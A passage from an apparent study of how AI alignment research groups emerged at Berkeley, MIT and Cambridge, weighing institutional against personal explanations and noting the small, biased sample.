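When only five groups are compared, an explanation can easily look convincing by luck. If each of the five explanations in the table applied to exactly two groups chosen at random, any one of them would have a one-in-ten chance of applying to Berkeley and MIT, because there are ten ways to choose two groups from five. The chance that at least one of the five would apply to that pair is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent.

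The real evidence is weaker than that calculation assumes. CSER and CFI had the same university and some of the same founders, so they hardly count as two separate cases. The explanations are also connected. Open Philanthropy gave Berkeley money partly because Russell was a respected champion, and the money let him take on more students. The explanation about champions also had to be adjusted after Rees didn't fit it, and an explanation adjusted to suit the cases will fit them better.

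Researchers' personal interests may explain the growth of alignment research better than any feature of their departments. Russell had worked on how machines could learn people's goals since 1998, and Tegmark wanted to apply physics to neural networks. Rees and Price had no comparable technical project. If Russell had spent his career at Cambridge, its engineers might have developed assistance games.

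The five groups are also a biased sample, because all of them took an interest in advanced AI. In 2016, hundreds of computer science departments had senior professors, doctoral students and papers at the right conferences but did no alignment research. Those advantages may help a group grow once somebody wants to start one, but they did not make most professors want to start one.

Following researchers who moved would be a stronger test. Several people trained at CHAI became professors in departments with no alignment group, and Krueger took his research from Cambridge to Montreal. The department probably matters if such groups usually do well in computer science departments and struggle elsewhere, but the researcher explains most of the success if the groups do equally well wherever that person goes.
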